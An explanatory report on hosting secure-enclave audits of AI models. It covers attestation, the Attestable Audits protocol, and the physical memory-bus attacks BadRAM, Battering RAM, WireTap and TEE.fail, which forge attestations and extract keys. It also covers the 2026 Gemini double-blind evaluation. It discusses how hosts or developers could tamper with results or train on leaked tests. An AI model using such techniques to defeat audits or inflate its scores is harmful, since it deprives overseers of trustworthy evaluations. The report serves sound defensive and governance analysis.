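# Who should host the hardware when an AI model is audited inside a secure enclave

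## How an audit inside an enclave works, and what the host controls

In an audit of an AI model, someone other than the model's developer chooses a set of tests, runs them on the model and reports the result. The auditor may be a regulator, a public institute or a private body. The tests may be exam questions with known answers, or requests for help with a weapon or a cyberattack that a safe model ought to refuse. If anyone can download the model, the auditor can run the tests on its own computers. But the companies that build the most capable models mostly don't allow downloads, and auditing one of their models involves both a model that the developer wants to keep secret and tests that the auditor wants to keep secret.

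The developer wants to protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They are expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model, including for purposes the developer forbids. The auditor wants to protect the tests. Once a developer has seen the questions, it can train the next model on them, either deliberately or because the prompts ended up in a training set unnoticed, and a good score then shows very little. Accidental leaks seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of them.

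Under the usual arrangements, one side has to take a risk. If the auditor sends its prompts through the developer's online interface, the developer's servers receive them in plain text, and the auditor has only a contract and a promise that nobody will log them. If the developer hands over the weights, it relies on the auditor to protect its most valuable asset, which developers rarely agree to do. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

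A third place to run the test is an enclave, also called a "trusted execution environment" (TEE). This is a region of a processor that isolates and encrypts a computation so that other software on the machine cannot read or change it. Engineers developed enclaves for cloud customers who did not want the cloud company to see their data. An audit extends the idea to two customers who also distrust each other. Trask and colleagues explain this with an old puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer but neither will reveal a bank balance. One of them starts an enclave with a small public program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running this program before they type in their balances. An enclave-based audit works in roughly the same way, with the weights and the tests in place of the balances. *Hardware-Enabled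 Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclaves as a way for officials or outside auditors to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights.

### What the chip does

Early enclaves held one small program. Most AI work uses a larger form, the confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and that of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is Nitro Enclaves.

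An ordinary computer keeps the data it is working on in readable form, in memory chips beside the processor. The machine's administrator can look at that data, and so can the hypervisor, the program that divides one server among several customers. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor creates a new key for it. The processor uses the key to encrypt data going to memory and decrypt it on the way back, then destroys the key when the virtual machine shuts down. Software on the machine cannot read that key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data. An observer can still see the pattern in which a program reads and writes its memory, as Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

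Encryption alone would not be enough, because the program inside the enclave handles everything unencrypted and could send it anywhere. Both sides therefore need to know which program is running. As the enclave starts, the machine computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any character in the file changes, and together the hashes make up the enclave's *measurement*. The measurement is useful only to someone who knows what it should be, so the parties must be able to read the source code, compile it themselves and get the same value. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, says this assurance fails if one party controls the build and the others cannot check it.

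*Attestation* lets people verify the measurement remotely. At the factory, the chip maker burns a secret into each chip. The chip derives its attestation key from that secret, and the maker publishes a certificate for the key's public half. The chip uses the attestation key to sign a report containing the measurement, and anyone can then check that a genuine chip produced the report. The party requesting it supplies a random number that the report must contain, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. The enclave also creates a new key pair when it starts and puts the public half in the report, so that only that enclave can read messages encrypted with it.

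The developer can then carry out *key release*. The encrypted weights can stay on the host's disks indefinitely because they are useless without their key. The enclave sends its attestation to a key server, which checks the signature and the measurement, encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it back. Gloria Z insists that the weights enter only after the check has succeeded, since otherwise secrets would sit inside a machine that nobody has confirmed. Cloud companies offer their own key servers, which are the convenient choice, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the cloud company could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights itself. An audit therefore loses much of its protection if the host also keeps the developer's keys.

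Large models complicate this because they run on graphics processors (GPUs), separate chips with their own memory. The main processor encrypts only its own memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU must hold code and data in readable form to compute with them, and that the connection between the two chips runs through parts of the system that the host controls. NVIDIA's recent GPUs therefore have their own burned-in identity key, sign a report on their firmware, and agree with the main processor's enclave on keys that encrypt the traffic between them. A complete check covers both chips. In the standard set-up that Intel (2026) documents, Intel's service checks the main processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no attestation at all.

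How much an enclave protects depends partly on the generation of GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts transfers to and from the main processor but leaves the GPU's own memory and the direct links between GPUs unprotected. The next generation, Blackwell, is designed to protect both, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a working Blackwell system with encrypted links between GPUs. Those links matter for the largest models, which need many GPUs at once.

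### One audit, from start to finish

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a full protocol for such an audit and a prototype. In the protocol, the auditor and the regulator are separate parties, and the developer never sees the tests.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image, generates a fresh key pair, and publishes an attestation that contains the public key.
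3. The developer compares the measurement with the known image and checks the signature against the chip maker's key. If both are right, it encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and uploads them. The auditor makes the same checks and uploads the test code and data in the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts both packages and runs the tests on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that keeps either side's code from interfering with the enclave's own records.
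5. The test code puts out a single aggregate result. The enclave publishes it in a public log, with a second attestation that ties it to the hashes of the weights, the code and the data. Then it shuts down.

Releasing only a single number in the last step protects the auditor, because a score reveals little about the auditor's questions. Outsiders can trust the score only because of the second attestation, which must cover the score as well as the hashes. Otherwise, whoever relays the announcement could change the number.

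After the fifth step, the hashes prove which file the enclave tested, but a developer could still submit a well-behaved model and sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues address this with a further protocol for everyday use, in which the model that serves the public also runs in an enclave. That enclave starts only if the hash of the model's weights matches the audited one. Without such a check, the audit certifies only the file that was tested, regardless of where the hardware was located.

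The prototype ran on four processor cores in AWS Nitro Enclaves, which do not support GPUs. The model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to about four bits per weight. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions, news summaries, and messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. Just under 2 percent of the chatbot messages were attempts to get around its safety rules. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside an enclave and an uncompressed version on a rented GPU. The table counts output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

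| | Enclave, four cores | Four cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave barely changed the model's speed or its answers, but it doubled the price, mainly because AWS requires a larger machine for it. Running without a GPU caused a much larger increase. Schnabl and colleagues say their prototype costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but the prices in their results show that this ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the extra computation for an H100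 enclave at less than 5 percent. The prototype's costs are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an audit today. It was a small, early system running a model that anyone can download, and it showed that the protocol works from end to end.

Schnabl and colleagues designed the protocol for untrusted machines, but they state that everyone must trust the maker of the enclave hardware. In the prototype, AWS both makes that hardware and owns the machines, so the host is not a separate party, and a developer or auditor who distrusted it would have had nobody else to rely on. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that the parties can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts the secrets in more enclaves, and a breach of any one of them is enough to leak the secrets.

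### Who does what

Six roles matter in the comparison of hosts.

| Role | What the party does |
|---|---|
| Host | Controls the building, the power and the physical machines |
| Launcher | Rents or starts the enclave on the host's machines |
| Developer | Owns the model, uploads the encrypted weights and releases their key |
| Auditor | Supplies the tests and reports the result |
| Chip maker | Designs the processor, burns in its secret and vouches for its attestation key |
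| Verifier | Checks the attestation and tells the others whether the enclave is genuine |

Writers on the subject conflate the host and the launcher more often than any other two roles. Trask and colleagues write that the party that launches the enclave gains one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. They are describing a customer who rents a machine in somebody else's data center, but they call this customer the "enclave hosting party", so a reader could conclude that hosting is nearly harmless. The data center's owner can also open the machine and attach instruments to it, which their argument about the launcher doesn't cover.

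The verifier checks the signature. Each party can act as its own verifier, as Trask and colleagues recommend, but people often rely on a service run by a chip maker or cloud company. If that service approved the wrong machine, the developer would send its key there.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides a standard vocabulary for the roles involved. It distinguishes the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier that checks the evidence, the party that relies on the verifier's answer, and the endorser, usually the manufacturer, that vouches for the machine. One entity can hold several roles, and this easily happens in AI audits. In the 2026 pilot that Trask and colleagues ran on a Gemini model, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and operated the service that signed and verified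 the attestation. One therefore has to ask which other roles the host holds, as well as who hosts the hardware.

### Three powers over an audit

A party to an audit can do harm in three ways, and each hosting arrangement can be judged by which parties could cause each kind of harm.

*Tampering* means making the published result differ from what the agreed tests would have shown on the agreed model. Somebody might alter the computation while it runs, or skip it and forge the attestation. The regulator and the public have the most to lose because they act on the score. A developer also has reason to fear tampering if a rival or a hostile government could use it to produce a failing score.

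*Extraction* means getting a copy of the weights or the tests out of the enclave. The developer worries about the weights and the auditor about the tests, so the same host can look safe to one and dangerous to the other. The developer has more to lose, because an auditor can replace leaked tests at some expense, but a developer cannot take back stolen weights.

*Denial* means preventing the audit from starting, interrupting it, or withholding the result. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not address availability, and that whoever controls the host machine can refuse service at will. Schnabl and colleagues also leave such attacks out of their protocol. A host needs no technical skill to deny an audit, since it can just turn off the machine. Other parties can also block the audit. The launcher can shut down the enclave, a verifier can fail to respond, and a developer can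 decline to release the key to its weights. Moving the machine elsewhere does not stop a developer from withholding the key. Denial is visible, but successful tampering or extraction might never be discovered.

One secret, the chip's attestation key, guards against both tampering and extraction. Someone who copies it can sign a report describing a secure enclave that does not exist. The developer's key server accepts the report and sends the key to the weights, and the auditor sends the tests. The forger can then make up any score and give it a valid signature. Trask and colleagues argue that cheating on an enclave would take collusion between the host and the chip maker, but this holds only as long as the host cannot get at the chip's secrets alone.

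The host has more opportunity than anyone else to attack the enclave, because physical attacks on enclaves exist and require access to the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note in passing that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may choose to trust machines on its own premises and distrust the same machines elsewhere. That rule is sensible for a company checking its own equipment. In an audit, both the developer and the auditor would like to apply it, but the machine can be on the premises of only one of them.

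## What chip makers' threat models exclude, and what physical attacks have shown

Makers of enclave hardware publish a threat model, which states the attackers and attacks the design should resist and those it excludes. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all offer protection from hostile software, including anything the machine's own administrator runs, but little protection from an administrator who opens the case and attaches instruments to the circuit board.

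In October 2025, after researchers had recorded the encrypted traffic between an AMD processor and its memory, AMD repeated that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and said that it therefore planned no mitigation (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that the customer assumes the hypervisor may try any attack, but trusts whoever has the hardware not to tap the memory, disturb the chip's voltage or open its package. In today's clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the hardware too, so the customer trusts that company with the hardware while treating its hypervisor as hostile. Some cruder physical attacks are in scope. For example, a thief who pulls out a memory module gets only encrypted data.

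Intel excludes nearly the same attacks. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) compares the original PC version of SGX, Intel's older enclave technology, with the version for large servers. Against hostile software, both versions keep data secret, detect changes to it and detect old data put back in its place. Against hardware attacks, the server version only keeps data secret. A footnote limits even that protection to attackers who see the encrypted data once, and not "while the system is changing the data", which happens throughout an audit.

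NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels (clues such as timing or memory traffic) and physical attack among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against. NVIDIA also promises that nobody with privileged access to the data center should see a model's weights "through normal platform control", but that does not cover soldering a device onto a memory module.

These exclusions make sense for the chip makers' intended customers. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud companies that want to host other people's work without having access to it, and to be able to tell customers so. Such a company worries about bugs, stolen passwords, rogue administrators and other tenants on the same server. It already guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own customers. Stronger physical protection would have slowed down every server to guard against an attacker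 that few customers feared.

Researchers who build on these chips tend to adopt the chip makers' exclusions. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about a generative model to outsiders, assumes an adversary with full control of the host machine but excludes attacks that use devices on the memory bus or physically swapped GPUs. An audit protocol built on the same chips has the same gap unless its designers close it another way.

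### Why memory is the weak point

The processor is hard to attack physically, but its memory is easier to attack because it sits in separate modules that plug into sockets, and everything the processor stores there travels over exposed connections.

The original SGX defended the connections between the processor and memory well. It kept a counter for each piece of protected memory and mixed it into the encryption, so the same data was encrypted differently each time the processor wrote it. A tree of checks, with its root inside the processor, let the chip detect whether anyone had altered the memory or restored an old copy. But SGX left the memory addresses unencrypted, and Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, used them to follow a program's pattern of reads.

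The tree was slow and could not cover much memory. In 2019 the largest protected area on any Intel chip was 93.5 megabytes, while even the small compressed model in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues takes up about 4 gigabytes. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight, so going from 512 megabytes to the terabyte that servers now support would take four more levels, which the processor would have to check as it worked. Intel removed the tree from its server chips, and the replacement adds only a small delay to each memory access.

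De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025), in *BadRAM*, compare what the memory encryption in each design provides.

| Design | Suits large memory | Keeps data secret | Detects altered data | Detects old data put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SGX | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Intel TDX | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arm CCA | Yes | Yes | No | No |

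AMD's entry needs a qualification because its processors also record which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and this stops a hostile hypervisor from swapping pages unnoticed. This check assumes that the memory modules behave correctly. Intel's entry depends on whether an integrity mode, available on some chips, is turned on. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on memory protection, explains that this mode stores a 28-bit checksum beside each line of memory. The checksum reveals changes, but it includes no counter, so an old line restored with its old checksum should still pass. The checksum also doesn't stop anyone from observing the memory.

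Watching a running machine can reveal data because all the large-memory designs encrypt deterministically, meaning the result depends only on the key, the data and the address. If an enclave writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. An observer cannot decrypt them directly, but can see when a value recurs and match it against cases where the value is known. With enough matches, the observer has a dictionary for translating encrypted values back into plain ones. The claim in *Attestable Audits* that encryption stops physical attackers is therefore too strong when the attacker can watch the machine while it runs.

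In its public description of its memory encryption, Intel lists attacks in which someone captures data and analyzes it later, and notes that they require special hardware. That requirement was reassuring only to the extent that the hardware was expensive.

### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

In less than a year, academic groups published four attacks that brought the price down to almost nothing.

| Attack | Published | Systems attacked | Cost of hardware | What it obtained |
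|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | About $10 | Defeated AMD's attestation |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, and the ability to corrupt it or restore old contents |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A copy of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A copy of the key behind Intel's attestation, and signing keys from inside an AMD enclave |

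BadRAM and Battering RAM make two addresses refer to the same physical location in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. BadRAM requires access to a memory module only once, so a technician, or conceivably a supplier, could carry it out before anyone loads a secret onto the machine. Intel's server chips already checked for duplicate addresses at startup, and AMD added a similar check in response to BadRAM.

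Battering RAM gets around the start-up check with an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and checks itself. Later, at the flip of a switch, it redirects protected addresses, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack leaves no trace and that an attacker might get access to the motherboard through data-center maintenance staff or government surveillance.

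WireTap and TEE.fail use an interposer to observe encrypted traffic without redirecting it, and exploit repetition in that traffic. The same group, mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue, developed both attacks. WireTap worked on DDR4, the older generation of server memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues wrote *TEE.fail* partly to find out what such an attack really costs. Lee and colleagues had earlier put the equipment at around $170,000, and companies that relied on enclaves had cited the expense as a reason not to worry. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and think a computer hobbyist could do the same. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at a company that builds on enclaves, the WireTap attack took under 45 minutes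 and the TEE.fail attack about 15. These figures leave out the skill and months of research involved, but the researchers have published their schematics.

On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues needed only one signature to recover the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. When a processor signs, the calculation uses values that depend on the secret key, and those values pass through memory in encrypted but recognizable form. The machine they attacked was fully updated and had the best security status Intel assigns. With the recovered key, they could create their own attestation keys and sign a report describing any enclave, on any computer. According to the engineer's post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed Intel's standard check at the highest level.

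The result on AMD was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the key that AMD's separate security processor uses to sign attestations. The chip was a recent one with "ciphertext hiding", which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory wires from doing so.

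Neither company treated the results as a product defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and says the research does not change Intel's earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

### The effect on GPUs

NVIDIA's protection for its GPUs depends partly on the processor they are paired with. For the H100, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a trusted Intel or AMD processor as a requirement for the integrity of the whole system. A complete check therefore covers both chips.

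Normally the program in the main processor's enclave collects the GPU's report and passes it on, so the verifier relies on that program to name the right GPU. An attacker with a copied Intel key doesn't need an enclave at all. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel half of the evidence and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, accepted the combination. The researchers then ran unprotected AI workloads while still passing NVIDIA's attestation, and they did not have to break anything on the GPU to do it.

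This matters for audits because any audit of a large model will run on GPUs. The GPU's report wasn't independent confirmation against this attack, though it looks independent because it comes from a second manufacturer. A verifier that knew which GPU belonged in which server might have noticed the mismatch, but the two reports could be verified without that check.

Nobody seems to have published a physical attack on the memory of a data-center GPU. One reason may be that an H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it much harder to tap than a module in a socket. De Meulemeester and colleagues name closely integrated memory and stronger encryption as the two sound remedies for attacks like theirs. But Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's system as proprietary, complex and hard to inspect, so the lack of published attacks is weak evidence that none would work.

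The GPU attacks that made news in 2026 used software rather than physical access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers GDDRHammer and GeForge, which disturb a GPU's memory until bits flip. GeForge gained full administrative control of a computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer card. This is alarming for a cloud company with untrustworthy tenants. But a host in an audit already has administrative control of its own computer, so an attack that gains only that control gives it nothing new.

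### What remains exposed in late 2026

The large-memory designs still use the same address-based encryption, which Intel's technical paper of April 2026 describes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes it cannot change the encryption engine of existing chips through a microcode update, the usual way to repair a processor already in service. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai writes that a repair means changing the hardware, and that waiting for one is not realistic. Sakurai also notes that the PC version of SGX resisted this kind of attack, but that Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

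The improvements so far solve only part of the problem. AMD's attestation now shows whether the start-up check for duplicate addresses has run and whether ciphertext hiding is on, so a verifier can refuse machines without them. The check protects against BadRAM, but not against an interposer that is activated only after the machine is running. *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk by researchers at TU Graz, made this point about a custom interposer that costs about $50.

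*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of EPYC Milan processors, the first AMD chips with SEV-SNP, so an attacker no longer has to open the case. Asad and colleagues confirm that the extraction permits forged attestations on those chips, and as the title suggests, a forger can present a vulnerable machine as an updated one. Accepting Milan hardware for an audit therefore means trusting everyone who has ever administered the machine.

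A claim against Intel in spring 2026 was less serious for audits because it involved Gemini Lake, a line of chips for inexpensive PCs that nobody would use to run a large model. A researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting a key from a Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to machines that lacked current fixes and were set up incorrectly.

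### What a host could do with this in an audit

A dishonest host could use such an attack to read secrets from the machine that runs the audit. The host would need only the key to the encrypted weights, and would not have to copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights off the memory bus, which none of these experiments attempted. That key arrives in a message that the enclave's private key can decrypt, and Chuang and colleagues have stolen a private key of that general kind from a working enclave. They took it from one computer on Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its contracts confidential, and used it to get the master key for the entire network without attacking attestation.

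The same theft would expose the auditor's tests, which reach the enclave by the same route. It would also work on AMD machines in principle, even though TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation key, because the host could hold a copy of the enclave's private key while the attestation remained genuine and passed every check. This is an inference from related experiments, since nobody has publicly demonstrated stealing a large model's weights from a GPU system in this way. I doubt that would reassure a developer much, given what the weights are worth.

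The other danger is that an attacker can use a copied attestation key to make a computation on an unprotected machine appear to run inside an enclave. WireTap demonstrated this on Secret's test network, where a machine with a forged attestation joined and received the secret from which the network derives its keys. A developer's key server would have no better way to tell a forged attestation from a real enclave's.

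Someone could buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to impersonate an enclave in a respectable data center, because a standard attestation identifies the kind of chip that signed it but not who has the chip. The forger would still need to intercept communication between the parties and the machine being impersonated, which the launcher or the host could do more easily than a stranger. A list of approved machines can exclude keys extracted from other machines, but it doesn't help if an approved machine's host copied the key.

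A chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but Sakurai points out that someone must first report the theft and that the company may then take time to act. Intel's attestation keys also change with each security update, so an old copy eventually stops being useful. But a host that still has the machine can extract the new key too.

### How far guarded buildings answer the problem

Chip makers reply that these attacks require access that a well-run data center denies to outsiders, which is a good answer to the problem they set out to solve. Asad and colleagues think the new attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model, since they require possession of a running machine. The engineer's post describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to get equipment past these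 defenses, attach it to a live server and collect the results, and each step might involve people who could reveal the attack.

TEE.fail also required more than a device attached to the memory. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system so that the data they wanted would pass through the one channel they could observe, and they controlled the enclave's timing to match. An intruder with physical access would therefore also need administrator access, while a host is already authorized to have both.

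The host's guards can keep out burglars, competitors, and perhaps a bribed technician, but they will admit whoever the host tells them to admit. If the host orders the attack, it also controls the badge records and camera footage that would expose an intruder, and it has the most reason to destroy them. In that case, KU Leuven's observation that the attack leaves no trace matters more than the site's perimeter security.

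Chuang and colleagues found a close parallel in BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. BuilderNet used TDX so that participants would not have to trust the people who operated its machines, even though Intel's threat model required that trust. They showed how a malicious operator could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of transactions without detection, though they tested this on an instance outside live service. Better guards would not have helped, because the operator was the party the design was supposed to restrain.

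An ordinary cloud company still has a commercial reason not to steal from its customers. Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, argues in remarks quoted in the engineer's post that no cloud company would order staff to do so when a single whistleblower could ruin the business. She thinks the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive for anyone to compel disclosure of customers' data, and she calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. If she is right, enclave-based audits rely on these chips to protect against the host, which even people who build the systems do not expect them to do.

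The deterrent also depends on what the host wants. A cloud company with thousands of customers gains little from one model's weights or one benchmark's questions. A host that needs a particular score or wants to examine a rival country's model has more to gain, and a government may be able to order a reluctant host to cooperate in secret. The vendors' reply is persuasive when the people guarding the machine have no stake in the audit and the parties to the audit can confirm that the machine is in the guards' building. When one of the two parties is the host, the other has to assume that an attack costs under $1,000, takes less than an hour and may never be detected.

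## The case for hosting in the developer's data center

Strong arguments support hosting an audit in the developer's data center, even though the developer owns the building, employs the guards, can open the server and has the most to gain from a good score. Google used this arrangement in 2026 for the first known audit to keep both a leading developer's weights and an outsider's tests secret inside an enclave.

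The main argument for hosting in the developer's data center is that it reduces the risk of theft. The developer already stores the weights behind its own defenses, and an audit on its own machines leaves them there. Hosting anywhere else requires a second copy at another site, with staff the developer did not choose, and a thief could attack whichever site was weaker. In *Double Blind Evals*, which describes Google's audit, Trask and colleagues count it as an advantage that the developer does not have to transfer weights to an evaluator's infrastructure.

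An outside host could see the size of a model's files even if they were encrypted. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that the size of the weights or of the serving code can be highly sensitive. From the size of the encrypted weights, for example, a host could estimate how many parameters (individual numbers) the model contains. A developer that hosts its own model avoids this leak because it already knows these sizes.

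The developer also has the machines and software to run the model, because it does so for customers every day. The software loads the weights, divides the work among many chips and returns the answers. In its audit, Google used its own Model Server and the software libraries it had written for Gemini. An outside host would have to get such software working on unfamiliar machines, and if the model then performed badly, the developer could blame the installation.

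These arguments fit Google better than most developers, because Google owns a large cloud business. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power, so cloud companies already guard buildings that hold their weights. Developers also let their weights be hosted elsewhere when it is profitable. Google offers Gemini to companies that want to run it on their own premises, and NVIDIA says that enclaves on its Blackwell GPUs keep those customers' prompts private while letting the model's owner guard against unauthorized access and tampering. A developer that relies on enclaves in customers' buildings can't easily argue that an enclave in an auditor's building is out of the question. It can fairly answer that hosting with an auditor adds risk without the revenue that customers bring in.

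### How much hardware a large model needs

Model size is another reason to host with the developer. The largest models need many GPUs working together, and if nobody else can provide an enclave that big, the audit has to run in the developer's data center.

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. The single GPU in Google's audit, an NVIDIA H100, had 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressing each parameter to 8 or 4 bits shrinks the model but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The table gives the smallest number of GPUs that could hold the weights, for both the H100 and the newer B300, which has 288 gigabytes according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*.

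| Bits per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | H100s needed (80 GB) | B300s needed (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 25 | 7 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 | 2 |

A working system needs more than this, because the GPUs also have to hold intermediate results and the text of each conversation. Some models are probably larger too. Trask and colleagues write that leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters, though developers seldom publish the figures.

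The unencrypted links between H100s matter because NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists only one mode for combining H100s or the similar H200s. A respondent in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that this mode does not encrypt the links.

Blackwell's encrypted links solve this within a single server. NVIDIA says up to eight B200s or B300s can share an enclave, at up to 98 percent of normal speed. A user in the forum thread confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion parameters at 16 bits with about 300 gigabytes to spare. The audit would occupy the whole server, since NVIDIA requires the operator to assign every GPU on the machine to the same confidential virtual machine.

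For models that do not fit on one server, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 main processors form one protected system. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to extend enclaves across a full rack. If each GPU had only as much memory as a B300, the rack could store about ten trillion parameters at 16 bits. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) covered the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Each chip produces its own attestation, so a verifier also has to establish that all the chips belong to the same rack. Google's audit was far smaller, and Trask and colleagues name multi-server clusters as their next milestone.

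Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has already run a fairly large model in an enclave without its developer's involvement. It tested GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs, using a platform from Tinfoil, the company whose blog carries McCann-Sayles and Verma's account. Ordinary use of the model took 6.7 percent longer with the enclave's protections on. The difference rose to 33 percent when Pour Demain added a tool that copies the model's internal activity, a kind of deep access that auditors want and developers rarely grant. The GPUs ran at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from encrypted traffic between them and the main processor, traffic that the tool splits into many small exchanges. The experiment is good evidence about speed, but not about whether the weights were safe from the machine's owner, because H200s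 leave the links between GPUs unencrypted.

A model's size therefore determines what kind of server an audit needs, but not who should host it. Anyone with enough money can buy an eight-GPU server, and sending 2,000 gigabytes over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes less than half an hour. Size is still a reason to use the developer's data center when a model is too big for one server, at least until auditors can get rack-sized enclaves and check them properly.

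The developer's everyday machines may not suit an audit either. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, Google trained the audited model on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but it ran the audit on an NVIDIA GPU. Trask and colleagues do not explain the choice. A likely reason is that NVIDIA's chips come with attestation that outsiders can check, and it is unclear whether a TPU could give an outside auditor equivalent evidence. If it can't, a developer that serves its models on its own chips has to adapt the models to other hardware before each audit, which makes hosting less convenient.

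### The Gemini evaluation of 2026

Google and its partners announced the audit on August 27, 2026. They called it a double-blind evaluation because neither side could see the other's material. It consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released in 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes each party's role.

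| Party | Part in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Google | Owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation |
| AVERI (AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a US nonprofit | Ran the first evaluation and graded the answers |
| MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks | Supplied the prompts for AVERI's evaluation |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute, a public body | Ran the second evaluation with its own prompts |
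| OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software | Wrote PySyft, the program that coordinated the parties |

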